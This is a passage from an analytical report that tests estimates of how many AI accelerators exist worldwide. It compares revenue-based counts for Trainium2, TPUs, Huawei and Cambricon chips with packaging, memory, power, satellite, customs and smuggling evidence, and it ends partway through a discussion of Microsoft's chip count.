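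Google is no longer the only buyer of TPUs. Anthropic committed to more than a million, of which SemiAnalysis counted about 400,000 as direct purchases and 600,000 as rentals through Google's cloud. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will rent them out. These chips come from the same production lines, so adding Anthropic's million to an estimate of all TPUs would count them twice. Direct buyers may also pay a different price from Google's, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that future cost figures will use an average across all TPU customers.

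### Amazon's Trainium2

There is no equivalent of Broadcom's accounts for Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon does much of the work itself through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it owns, and its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU. Epoch AI therefore estimated the number of Trainium2s from the buildings that house them, and in early January 2026 it published a figure of 2.5 million. On 5 February Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch's estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, which Epoch adopted in March.

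Amazon built most of its large Trainium2 sites for Anthropic, under the name Project Rainier. Epoch used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate how many chips were running at two of them by the end of 2025. It arrived at about 714,000 in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi, or 1.03 million in all. To get from there to the whole fleet it needed two more numbers, the campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s and Anthropic's share of everybody's:

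all Trainium2s = chips at the two campuses ÷ (campuses' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

Epoch has since set out ranges of 70% to 85% for the first share and 60% to 90% for the second. The total depends heavily on where in those ranges the truth lies:

| Campuses' share of Anthropic's chips | Anthropic's share of all chips | Campuses' share of all chips | Implied total |
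|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 42% | 2.5 million |
| 78% | 75% | 58% | 1.8 million |
| 85% | 90% | 77% | 1.4 million |

The January estimate corresponds to the bottom of both ranges, with well over half of all Trainium2s outside the two campuses. Amazon's figure requires both shares to be near the top of their ranges. Some evidence supported high shares. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2s grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, around the time Rainier came online, which suggests that Rainier made up most of the fleet. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside customer and needed far more Trainium2s than Amazon did for its own services. It also estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, most of which predated the two campuses, was only about 15% of what Anthropic had at the end of the year. Anthropic's share of the whole fleet was the weaker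 of the two inputs, and Epoch describes the range for that share as a rough guess.

The count of chips at the campuses also looks too high, so the shares may not be the whole explanation. Epoch thinks the two sites already had 750,000 Trainium2s by the middle of 2025. But in its revised timeline, Amazon received 300,000 in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, the same total. That would leave no Trainium2s for Amazon's own services, for other customers or for the capacity Anthropic had before Rainier. Either the deliveries came earlier than Epoch assumes or the campuses had fewer chips. Applying the middle shares in the table to a fleet of 1.4 million gives about 810,000 chips at the campuses by the end of the year, a fifth fewer than Epoch's estimate. The mid-2025 figures give some reason to doubt Epoch AI's description of large Trainium datacentres as "a robust floor on volumes".

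An interval of Epoch's usual width, about 1.5× in either direction, would have run from 1.7 million to 3.8 million and missed Amazon's figure. The model with the ranges above gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, which just includes it. A much older forecast from the bank Morgan Stanley was more accurate. In February 2025 the bank expected TSMC to make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year, and adding Epoch's 300,000 for 2024 gives exactly Amazon's 1.4 million.

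Amazon's own figure isn't precise either. Its results described Trainium2 as "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed", and on the earnings call Amazon said "over 1.4 million", so the number is a minimum. "Landed" could mean that the chips had arrived or that they were running. "Fully subscribed" suggests they were running, since customers can't use chips that haven't been installed. The figure is probably for 5 February rather than 31 December, because the statement appeared outside the section on the quarter's finances.

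These ambiguities mean the estimate for the end of 2025 could be too high or too low. Deliveries in the second half of 2025 averaged about 3,500 chips a day on Epoch's timeline. If 1.4 million chips had arrived by 5 February, about 1.27 million had arrived by the end of December. If 1.4 million were running by 5 February and installation takes three months, Amazon had received that many by early November and about 1.6 million by the end of the year. Epoch kept 1.4 million as its central estimate and suggested error bars of around 10%, which are slightly too narrow to include 1.6 million.

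The correction removed 1.1 million chips, or about 0.7 million H100e. That is under 4% of the world total at the end of 2025, but nearly half of the earlier estimate for Amazon's most important chip.

Estimates of the 2024 volume of Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, range from 200,000 to a million. Each is about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, so a million of them come to 0.2 million H100e. The newer chips matter more, but in February 2026 Epoch AI left out Trainium3, which had become generally available two months earlier, because there was too little evidence. In October, 鲍 quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That rate comes to 6,200 a day, or around 570,000 a quarter. Jassy didn't separate Trainium from Nvidia's chips, so this is the most Trainium could have accounted for at that time.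 金融界 reported that Amazon expects Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, to have ten times Trainium3's computing power. The split between those two generations will then matter more than the total number of chips.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei does sell Ascend chips to other companies, but Epoch AI relies on outside estimates of how many instead of a revenue model. For 2025 it drew on the US Commerce Department, Bloomberg, the research firm Bernstein and SemiAnalysis:

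| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch's best estimate | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 might cover only chips made entirely in China. That would leave out chips built with the memory and TSMC processor dies that Huawei imported until the United States tightened its export controls.

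Bernstein and SemiAnalysis agree fairly well on the total number of chips but not on the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs. At about 0.35 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C, SemiAnalysis's chips come to about 560,000 H100e and Bernstein's to 390,000. The two estimates differ by 13% in chips but by 30% in computing power. Epoch sided with SemiAnalysis because of its more detailed work and greater expertise in semiconductors. Epoch's 90% interval for 2025, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, excludes Bernstein's figure. That interval seems too narrow, because the choice between the two estimates rests mainly on a judgement about which analyst to trust.

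Huawei's sales seem to have accelerated since. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) gave Epoch's cumulative sales totals up to March 2026 as 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs. The earlier estimates imply 650,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, so either Huawei sold about 257,000 in one quarter or Epoch has raised its figure for 2025. Cottier and Bye considered their estimate for Huawei's large datacentre in Inner Mongolia plausible because the site would need only 11% of the 910Cs sold. But they had used the same sales data to decide which chips the buildings held, so the comparison can't confirm the sales data.

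Even a large error in estimating Huawei's output would hardly affect the world total. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, so doubling Huawei's output would add only about 4% of Nvidia's. But the same error would be one of the largest possible in a forecast about China.

Cambricon is a smaller designer in Beijing, which Epoch AI has added to the five it covered at first. It publishes unit sales, which is rare, but the published total mixes datacentre accelerators with tiny "edge" chips for use inside other devices. In 2025 it sold 117,436 chips of all kinds. Epoch separated them in four steps:

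1. Cambricon's sales grew 201.57% in 2025, so it sold about 38,943 chips in 2024. Its production grew 409.84% to 127,673, so it made about 25,042 chips in 2024.
2. Analysts had independently estimated 2024 shipments of its main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, at 25,000 to 26,000. Epoch therefore treated the 25,042 as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,901 chips sold as edge chips.
3. Edge products brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan ($65) per chip. A datacentre accelerator costs far more than that, which supports the split.
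4. Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan. At 471 yuan each, that is about 7,200 edge chips, which leaves roughly 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

The second step is the weakest, because it subtracts chips made from chips sold. Cambricon's production figure covers all its products, and some of the chips it sold in 2024 could have been older accelerators from stock. But ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s that year, which is 80% of 25,042, and it is widely thought to be the unnamed customer behind 79% of Cambricon's 2024 revenue.

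Without the correction, the 2024 count would be 56% too high. For 2025 the difference is under 7%, because sales of accelerators had grown so much. Cambricon reportedly aims for 500,000 units in 2026, of which at most 300,000 would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. Epoch's summary table lists all 500,000 under those two chips, so using that figure could overcount them by at least 200,000. Cambricon's entire 2025 sales amount to about 29,000 H100e at Epoch's rate of 0.26 H100e per Siyuan 590.

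### The designers left out

Epoch AI believes that all the designers it doesn't cover account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on brief research into each company, on industry estimates, and on who uses the scarce memory and packaging that accelerators need. It also argues that it would have heard more about any other company whose chips had reached the scale of AMD's or Amazon's Trainium. That argument is reasonable for a company that has to find customers for its chips, but weaker for one like Microsoft that can install its own chips without telling anyone.

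The known numbers for 2025 are small. In March 2026 Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, most of them probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Even 900,000 chips at a quarter of an H100 each would be 225,000 H100e. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but it later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory and probably fell short. These generous figures add up to less than half a million H100e, compared with about 2.2 million for 10% of the world total. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chip, but Epoch AI thinks Microsoft and Meta each make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. Among the start-ups, Groq expected $500 million of revenue in 2025 before Nvidia absorbed much of the company, and Cerebras has a large deal with OpenAI but has disclosed little about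 shipments.

The omitted designers began to ship more chips in 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom started shipping OpenAI's first custom chip in its third fiscal quarter, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reported that shipments of Meta's chips were growing. If HSBC was right that Google accounts for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, other customers spent around $2.5 billion that quarter. At the v7's price of about $5,200 per H100e, this would buy roughly half a million H100e, or 6% to 8% of the 6 to 8 million that the world was probably adding each quarter. Some of the money may have paid for Anthropic's TPUs, which are already in the count. The 10% limit therefore still looks right for 2026, with more margin for the accumulated stock than for new sales.

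The assumption that omitted designers make up no more than 10% of the total is less safe for 2027. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan describes a commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips that year and a first order from Meta for 1 gigawatt, with deliveries starting in the second half. A million TPU v7s need a little over a gigawatt, so at that efficiency the two orders come to at most 5.4 million H100e. Broadcom also had $6 billion of orders from two other customers, enough for perhaps another 1.2 million H100e. If world sales keep growing at 2.5× per year, the tracked designers will sell about 73 million H100e in 2027, and all these orders would make up about 8% of the combined total. Microsoft, Cerebras, Intel and all other omitted designers could then account for only about 2% between them before the omitted share passed 10%.

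## Checking the count against factories, power and customs records

Estimates based on revenue use many of the same prices and analysts' reports, so two of them can agree and both be wrong. Factory capacity, electricity use, buildings and trade records provide other kinds of evidence, although some of it also depends on those estimates.

### Packaging and memory

TSMC packages nearly every high-end accelerator with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which connects the dies and memory through a thin layer of silicon wiring. Each wafer of this wiring holds many packages, and the number of wafers TSMC can process limits the number of accelerators:

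accelerators = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × share of packages that work

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI collected industry estimates for the end of each year:

| End of year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

Packaging starts roughly eight weeks before a chip is sold. If capacity rises steadily between the middles of these ranges, TSMC can process about 960,000 wafers for chips sold in 2026. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 87% of capacity in 2025, and the same share in 2026 would give them 835,000 wafers. If 15 Blackwell-sized packages fit on each wafer and 95% of them work, those wafers would yield 11.9 million working packages. That would be 30 million H100e if they were all B300s.

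Sales growing at 2.5× per year would reach about 29 million H100e in 2026, just under that ceiling. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the ceiling would be 26 million with 13 packages per wafer and 34 million with 17. Capacity is also uncertain. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* relayed a forecast from the research firm TrendForce of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would also raise the ceiling to about 34 million. Including Trainiums would lower the average H100e per package, and Rubins should raise it.

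The supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits how many accelerators can be made, but this limit is harder to convert into chips because the supply estimates are in dollars. Micron, one of the three main makers, put the whole market for this memory at about $35 billion in 2025. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, that buys 1.75 to 3.5 billion gigabytes. A B300 needs 288 gigabytes, so the memory would be enough for 6 to 12 million B300s, or 15 to 31 million H100e. Designers sold about 13 million H100e that year, which is below that range.

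Memory is now a tighter limit than packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% to 99% of packaging capacity around the turn of 2025, then 83% to 86% as TSMC expanded. Their share of memory rose to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

Epoch's own factory check starts from its chip sales estimates. It adds chips that designers had made but not sold, works out how many wafers and how much memory all of them needed, and compares the result with supply. This can't confirm the sales estimates, but it can catch an overcount. For 2025 the four designers come out at about 87% of packaging and 90% of memory, so raising every chip estimate by more than about 11% would require more memory than the world produced. (Their share of advanced processor wafers was only about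 10%, because phones and other products use the rest, so those wafers set no useful limit.)

With an 11% margin, the check can miss a large error in one company's count. At 96 GB each, the 1.1 million Trainium2s that Epoch at first overcounted would have needed $1 billion to $2 billion of memory. That is only 3% to 6% of the 2025 supply, so the check would probably have missed the error.

Undercounts are harder still to detect. They would show up as unexplained supply, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* groups that under "Other" with chips from designers it doesn't track, idle capacity and suppliers' stocks. In the last quarter of 2024, "Other" made up 36% of memory, about $2.65 billion. Over half of that was probably Chinese stockpiling. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in December alone, just before American export controls took effect.

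Factory output also exceeds sales. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, and the April 2025 export ban had left another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s unsold. Counting chips made instead of chips sold would add about 0.8 million H100e.

The most independent evidence comes from analysts who estimate wafer use themselves. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, close to Epoch's estimate of 187,000. For Google's TPUs, JP Morgan's estimates were higher than Epoch's by 37% for 2024 and 19% for 2025. JP Morgan attributes those wafers to Broadcom, so some of the gap may be Meta's chips. The gap is still a reason to take the upper half of Epoch's TPU range seriously.

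### Electricity

A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is the maximum sustained power it is specified to draw. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* converts it into the peak power of a whole site:

site power = number of chips × TDP × 2.03 × PUE

The 2.03 multiplier accounts for the rest of the server, plus networking and storage. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a datacentre's total power divided by the power its computers use, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses. The paper puts it at 1.10 for AI datacentres in 2025. An H100 has a TDP of 700 watts, so it needs about 1,560 watts of site power (700 × 2.03 × 1.10), and 200,000 of them need about 310 megawatts.

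The paper's calculated power figures had a correlation of 0.97 with those that owners had reported. The correlation would be just as high if every calculated figure were 30% too large, so it does not show that the calculations are accurate.

Leaving out some of the overhead noticeably raises the estimate. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, allowed 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-GPU server and calculated that 20 megawatts would power about 16,000 H100s. The formula above, which also covers cooling and the equipment outside the server, gives 12,800.

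Forecasters more often need to go from power to chips. OpenAI has disclosed the total capacity of the datacentres it rents, and Epoch AI converted it using Nvidia's specifications and an assumed mix of chips:

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity (gigawatts) | Epoch's estimate (H100e) | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million | 1,120 |

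Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the conversion rate goes out of date quickly. Applying the 2023 rate to the 2025 capacity gives 950,000 H100e, a little over half of Epoch's figure.

The next table shows what 1.9 gigawatts could run if OpenAI had only one kind of chip. It uses the formula above with the 2025 PUE:

| Chip | TDP (watts) | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 | 2.13 million | 0.68 million |
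| H100 | 700 | 1.22 million | 1.22 million |
| B200 | 1,000 | 0.85 million | 2.15 million |
| B300 | 1,400 | 0.61 million | 1.54 million |

The estimate varies by a factor of three depending on the chip assumed, or by a factor of nearly two if the A100 is excluded. Epoch's 1.7 million fits a fleet that was mostly Blackwells by computing power, with many older chips still running. The B300 estimate is lower than the B200 estimate because both chips have the same 8-bit speed and the B300 draws more power. The B300 estimate is probably too low, since the 2.03 ratio comes from an H100 server and the other equipment in a Blackwell rack doesn't need as much power relative to the chips.

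OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which allows a rough check on the size of its fleet. If the fleet grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e over the year, OpenAI paid about $1.70 to $2.00 per H100e-hour, depending on how quickly the chips arrived. That is a believable price for such a large customer, while the $3.50 to $4.00 implied by a fleet half the size is too high to be easily believed.

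Converting power to H100e is less reliable for companies that use other designers' chips. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio of H100e to gigawatts, that would be 1.25 million H100e, but Anthropic uses many Trainiums and TPUs, and Epoch estimates only "1 million or more".

There is no worldwide figure for AI's electricity use that could be converted into a count of accelerators. Pilz and Heim estimated that all the world's datacentres drew about 45 gigawatts in 2023, but considered it infeasible to separate AI's share from the rest, because one building can house both. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, 16 million operating H100e would need about 18 gigawatts at full load.

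### Buildings and clusters

Satellite images show datacentre buildings and their cooling equipment, and permits often state how much power a site will have. Both usually give an estimate in megawatts, which researchers must then convert into a number of chips. Company announcements sometimes give the number of chips directly.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* collected such evidence into a dataset of about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. Each system had to be on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. The researchers ran automated web searches covering six years in consecutive 12-day windows and used a language model to extract possible systems from more than 20,000 websites. They also used company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and searches by two Chinese-language analysts.

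The dataset covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers, and the coverage is very uneven:

| Chips or owner | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia H20 | 0% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 14–25% |
| Amazon's H100s | 0% |

Nvidia and AMD want publicity for their customers' clusters. Google has less reason to announce a building full of TPUs, and Chinese owners have reasons to keep quiet.

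The researchers estimated coverage by comparing their dataset with outside estimates of chip production and ownership, so dividing the dataset's total by its coverage just gives those estimates back. The dataset's confirmed systems had 1.2 million chips, which would mean 12 million worldwide if coverage were 10% and 6 million if it were 20%.

The dataset is much better for trends among the largest systems, because big clusters attract attention and a missing small cluster doesn't affect the world's top ten. Across the 57 systems that entered the top ten, the paper found that performance grew 2.5× per year, with a 90% interval of 2.4× to 2.7×. Some large clusters are probably missing too, since the dataset had a plausible match for only about half of the 25 largest known training runs.

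Trends in the dataset's total are less reliable because its coverage changes. The Chinese systems it lists had 3.5 times as much computing power at the end of 2024 as a year earlier, while the market research firm IDC estimated that China's total grew 1.7×. The dataset covered about 10% of IDC's total in 2023 and 20% in 2024, so about half of the apparent growth came from better coverage.

The dataset is still useful as a lower bound, because if the systems exist, the world has at least that many chips. The researchers left planned systems and possible duplicates out of their analysis, which makes the bound safer. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds. But the bound depends on the accuracy of the count at each site, and the doubts about Epoch's estimate for Amazon's Project Rainier show that chips can be hard to count even at a large,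 well-photographed campus.

### Customs records and smuggling

Most advanced AI chips leave Taiwan after packaging, so they should appear in trade statistics, but they are hard to find there because customs codes don't have a category for AI accelerators. Many also enter a country inside servers, which customs officers record separately from chips. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) found that the United States reported only 3% of world chip imports in 2023, although its consumption implied about 15%. An estimate based only on chip imports would therefore greatly understate purchases by the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

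Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) describes AI Chip Imports, a dataset that combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Yam News (2026) put the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. It also reported that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so the average chip there has a little over half the computing power of the average chip worldwide.

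These shares are close to those in the supercomputer dataset, where the United States had about 75% and China 15%. They refer to where the chips are, which may not be where their users are. For example, Chinese companies can legally rent chips in other countries.

Smuggling makes national shares less certain. A chip enters the world total when Nvidia sells it to a server maker or a cloud company and records the revenue. If somebody later smuggles it from Malaysia to China, the two countries' counts change but the world total doesn't. The world total would be wrong only if a forecaster added up national estimates and counted the chip in both countries.

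Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the amount smuggled into China in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which alleged that about 280,000 H100e had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025. Epoch lowered that figure to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100e and the second about 700,000. Combining the two gave 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

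Most of the uncertainty in the first estimate comes from the detection rate, which Epoch put at 10% to 80%, with a median of about 25%. That median is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, crimes that may have little in common with shipping servers through Malaysia. The two methods give overlapping estimates, which lends them some support, but the number of sellers and their sales are also guesses based on press reports.

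Smuggling affects estimates of China's stock much more than estimates of the world's. Epoch's comparisons imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025, or 6% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e raises its share to 9%, and adding 1.6 million raises it to 14%. The world total stays at 20 million in each case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that its ownership totals for China exclude smuggled chips.

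Trade records contain some direct signs of smuggling, but two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found that China reported 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan did. They explained that China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese only in the Chinese figures. Some of those servers also have no accelerators.

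Nanos and colleagues used prices to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. They estimated the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If every server cost $400,000 and held eight B200s or B300s, the trade would include 220,000 chips, or about 560,000 H100e.

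They also estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. By the same power conversion as before, that is about 1 million H100e if the chips were all H100s and 1.7 million if they were all B200s. The figure dates from December 2026, so it doesn't contradict Epoch's median for the end of 2025. Part of their evidence is that they can find far fewer GPUs in datacentres outside China than factories have shipped. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so would chips in warehouses and datacentres that they missed, and the trade records are better evidence.

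### Cloud regions and price lists

Cloud companies publish the hourly price of each type of machine and the regions where customers can rent it. TechInsights' *Huge accelerator capacity headlines do not compute*, written around the start of 2024, combined this information with cloud revenue and usage data from companies that help customers manage their cloud accounts. It concluded that public clouds had used at least 878,000 accelerators over the previous year, generating $5.8 billion in revenue, and at least 7.5 million ordinary processors.

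(TechInsights says these accelerators provided 7 million GPU-hours, which would mean over $800 an hour. It must have meant 7 billion, which gives a more sensible 83 cents and would keep 878,000 chips busy about 90% of the time.)

TechInsights thought this was small compared with the capacity that cloud companies were announcing, and used Amazon to explain the gap. Amazon said it placed H100s in clusters of 20,000 and offered them in three regions, in machines with eight GPUs each. One cluster per region would make 7,500 machines. Renting them all out continuously at the list price of $98 an hour each would bring in about $6.5 billion a year, or 8% of the cloud division's 2023 revenue. TechInsights found that implausible for a product only three months old, and concluded that much of the announced capacity was idle or not yet sold.

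Idle chips are only one explanation. Large customers pay much less than the list price, Amazon may not have filled its clusters yet, and chips that a cloud company uses for its own services never appear as rented machines. Epoch's sales table lists about 3.1 million accelerators sold before 2024, so TechInsights found a little over a quarter of them. That share is reasonable for a minimum count that leaves out Meta's chips, most of Google's internal TPUs and every private server room.

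Price lists have probably become a worse guide since then, because AI developers now rent whole datacentres under private contracts. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI site in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e. A count based on published regions and machine types would miss that site's chips.

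## From chips sold to chips running in cloud datacentres

Fewer chips are running in cloud datacentres than have been sold, because some are not yet installed, some have failed or been retired, and some are outside the cloud. When sales grow as fast as they did in 2025 and 2026, installation delays account for much more of the gap than failures and retirements.

### Installation delay

The simplest way to allow for the delay is to assume that every chip takes the same time (the lag) to go from sale to operation:

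operating stock today = sold stock one lag ago

The table applies this to the extrapolated total for September 2026, beside Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025:

| Lag | End of 2025 (million H100e) | End of September 2026 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| None (sold stock) | 20 | 39 |
| One quarter | 16 | 31 |
| Two quarters | 12 | 25 |

If the sold stock grows by a factor of g per year and the lag between sale and operation is L years, the share of sold chips in operation is 1 ÷ g^L. At 2.5× growth per year, that share is 80% with a lag of one quarter and 63% with a lag of two. If growth slowed to 1.2× per year, 91% of the chips would be running with a two-quarter lag.

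The best evidence on the lag comes from CoreWeave. In May 2025 it disclosed that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it. By late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks". But Nvidia can record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, for example when it delivers chips to a server maker. The lag then also includes the time spent building and shipping the servers, which CoreWeave's figure leaves out. CoreWeave's figure is also a poor guide to the lag for a buyer whose building isn't ready. One quarter is a reasonable central assumption for the world, and two quarters is a cautious one.

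### Are the chips in warehouses?

Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks the lag is far longer. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), he argues that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by hyperscalers and neoclouds, which then take years to install the chips.

A two-year lag can't be right for the whole market. With that lag, only chips sold before 2024, about 1.6 million H100e, would have been running at the end of 2025, but OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. A lag of several months, or even a year, is harder to rule out.

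Part of Zitron's case is about electricity. Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* put Nvidia's sales at about 1.6 gigawatts of GPUs a quarter, which would need at least 1.95 gigawatts of power to run. That allows little for other equipment. With the overheads from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the same GPUs would need about 3.6 gigawatts, which strengthens Zitron's point. But the size of a stockpile can't be estimated from this demand without a world figure for the power that became available to AI each quarter.

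Rental prices don't show how many of the chips sold are running either. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so working chips were in demand, but prices would also rise if chips were sitting idle waiting for electricity.

#### Microsoft's 2.2 million chips

Most of the hard evidence concerns Microsoft, which doesn't disclose how many GPUs it has. eWEEK's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) says that in August 2026 the Guardian, working with Zitron, reported on internal documents showing about 2.2 million AI accelerators installed by the middle of the year. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026) reported that this was about half of what experts had expected, and sources inside Microsoft said the total had hardly changed in a year. Zitron later added that the chips came to 1.993 gigawatts and about $50 billion of GPUs, mostly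 H100s and H200s. In September Bloomberg reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of datacentre capacity were for AI chips.

Microsoft said the Guardian's estimates were inaccurate and relied on incorrect assumptions, but it didn't say which ones. It pointed out that it uses many kinds of chip, including its own and those of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. In July it had told investors that it added another gigawatt of capacity during the quarter and that demand still exceeded supply.

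The experts based their expectations on power capacity. If Microsoft had 10 gigawatts of AI datacentres, it should have had about 6.4 million accelerators. If it had 1.23 gigawatts in 2024 and had since added 5, it should have had about 4 million. Both calculations use about 1,560 watts per chip, the site power of an H100, and assume that nearly all the new capacity was for AI.

Bloomberg's report undermines that assumption. Two gigawatts would hold only about 1.3 million H100s at the same rate, so Microsoft has more chips than the method predicts. Most of the millions of chips counted as missing probably never existed. Zitron also accuses Microsoft of misleading people about how much of its new capacity was for AI, a separate complaint from having millions of chips in storage.

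It is more useful to compare the 2.2 million with what Microsoft bought. Epoch AI assigns it about 21% of Nvidia's datacentre revenue. The table applies that share to chips sold by April 2026, which leaves about a quarter for installation:

| Chips | Sold outside China (million) | Microsoft's 21% (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 | 0.90 |
| Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.5 | 0.53 |
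| November 2025 to April 2026, taken as all B300s | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| Total | 9.3 | 1.95 |

A100s and AMD chips would add perhaps 300,000 to 400,000, bringing the total to about 2.3 million. Microsoft's share is uncertain. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hoppers in 2024, only 18% of Epoch's total for that year. Using 18% throughout would give about 2.0 million chips. Both totals are close to the number in the internal documents.

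The mix of chips is less certain. ServerNews reported that Nvidia's public statements implied Microsoft should have about a million Blackwells, which is also the table's figure, but that it had installed fewer than half of them. The spending figures suggest a similar gap. Zitron's figure is $50 billion, while 21% of Nvidia's compute hardware revenue up to April 2026 is about $76 billion. The difference would buy about 600,000 B300s.

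Some of this could be a confusion of units. Nvidia has publicly counted each Blackwell die as a GPU, so a million "GPUs" could mean 500,000 packages, in which case hardly any would be missing. That wouldn't explain the gap in spending, though.

The claim that the total had hardly changed in a year is the hardest to reconcile with the sales estimates. Microsoft's estimated share of Nvidia's sales over the year to April 2026 is nearly a million chips. If the total was already near 2.2 million in mid-2025, it was also far above the roughly 1.3 million that the sales estimates imply for that date. The internal count may include older or smaller cards that the sales estimates leave out, and new chips may have replaced some of them.

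The power figure of 1.993 gigawatts, spread over 2.2 million chips, is also oddly low at about 900 watts each, far below an H100's site power. It probably covers little more than the chips, so it may not be comparable with Bloomberg's 2 gigawatts, even though the two are close.

#### Where the missing Blackwells might be

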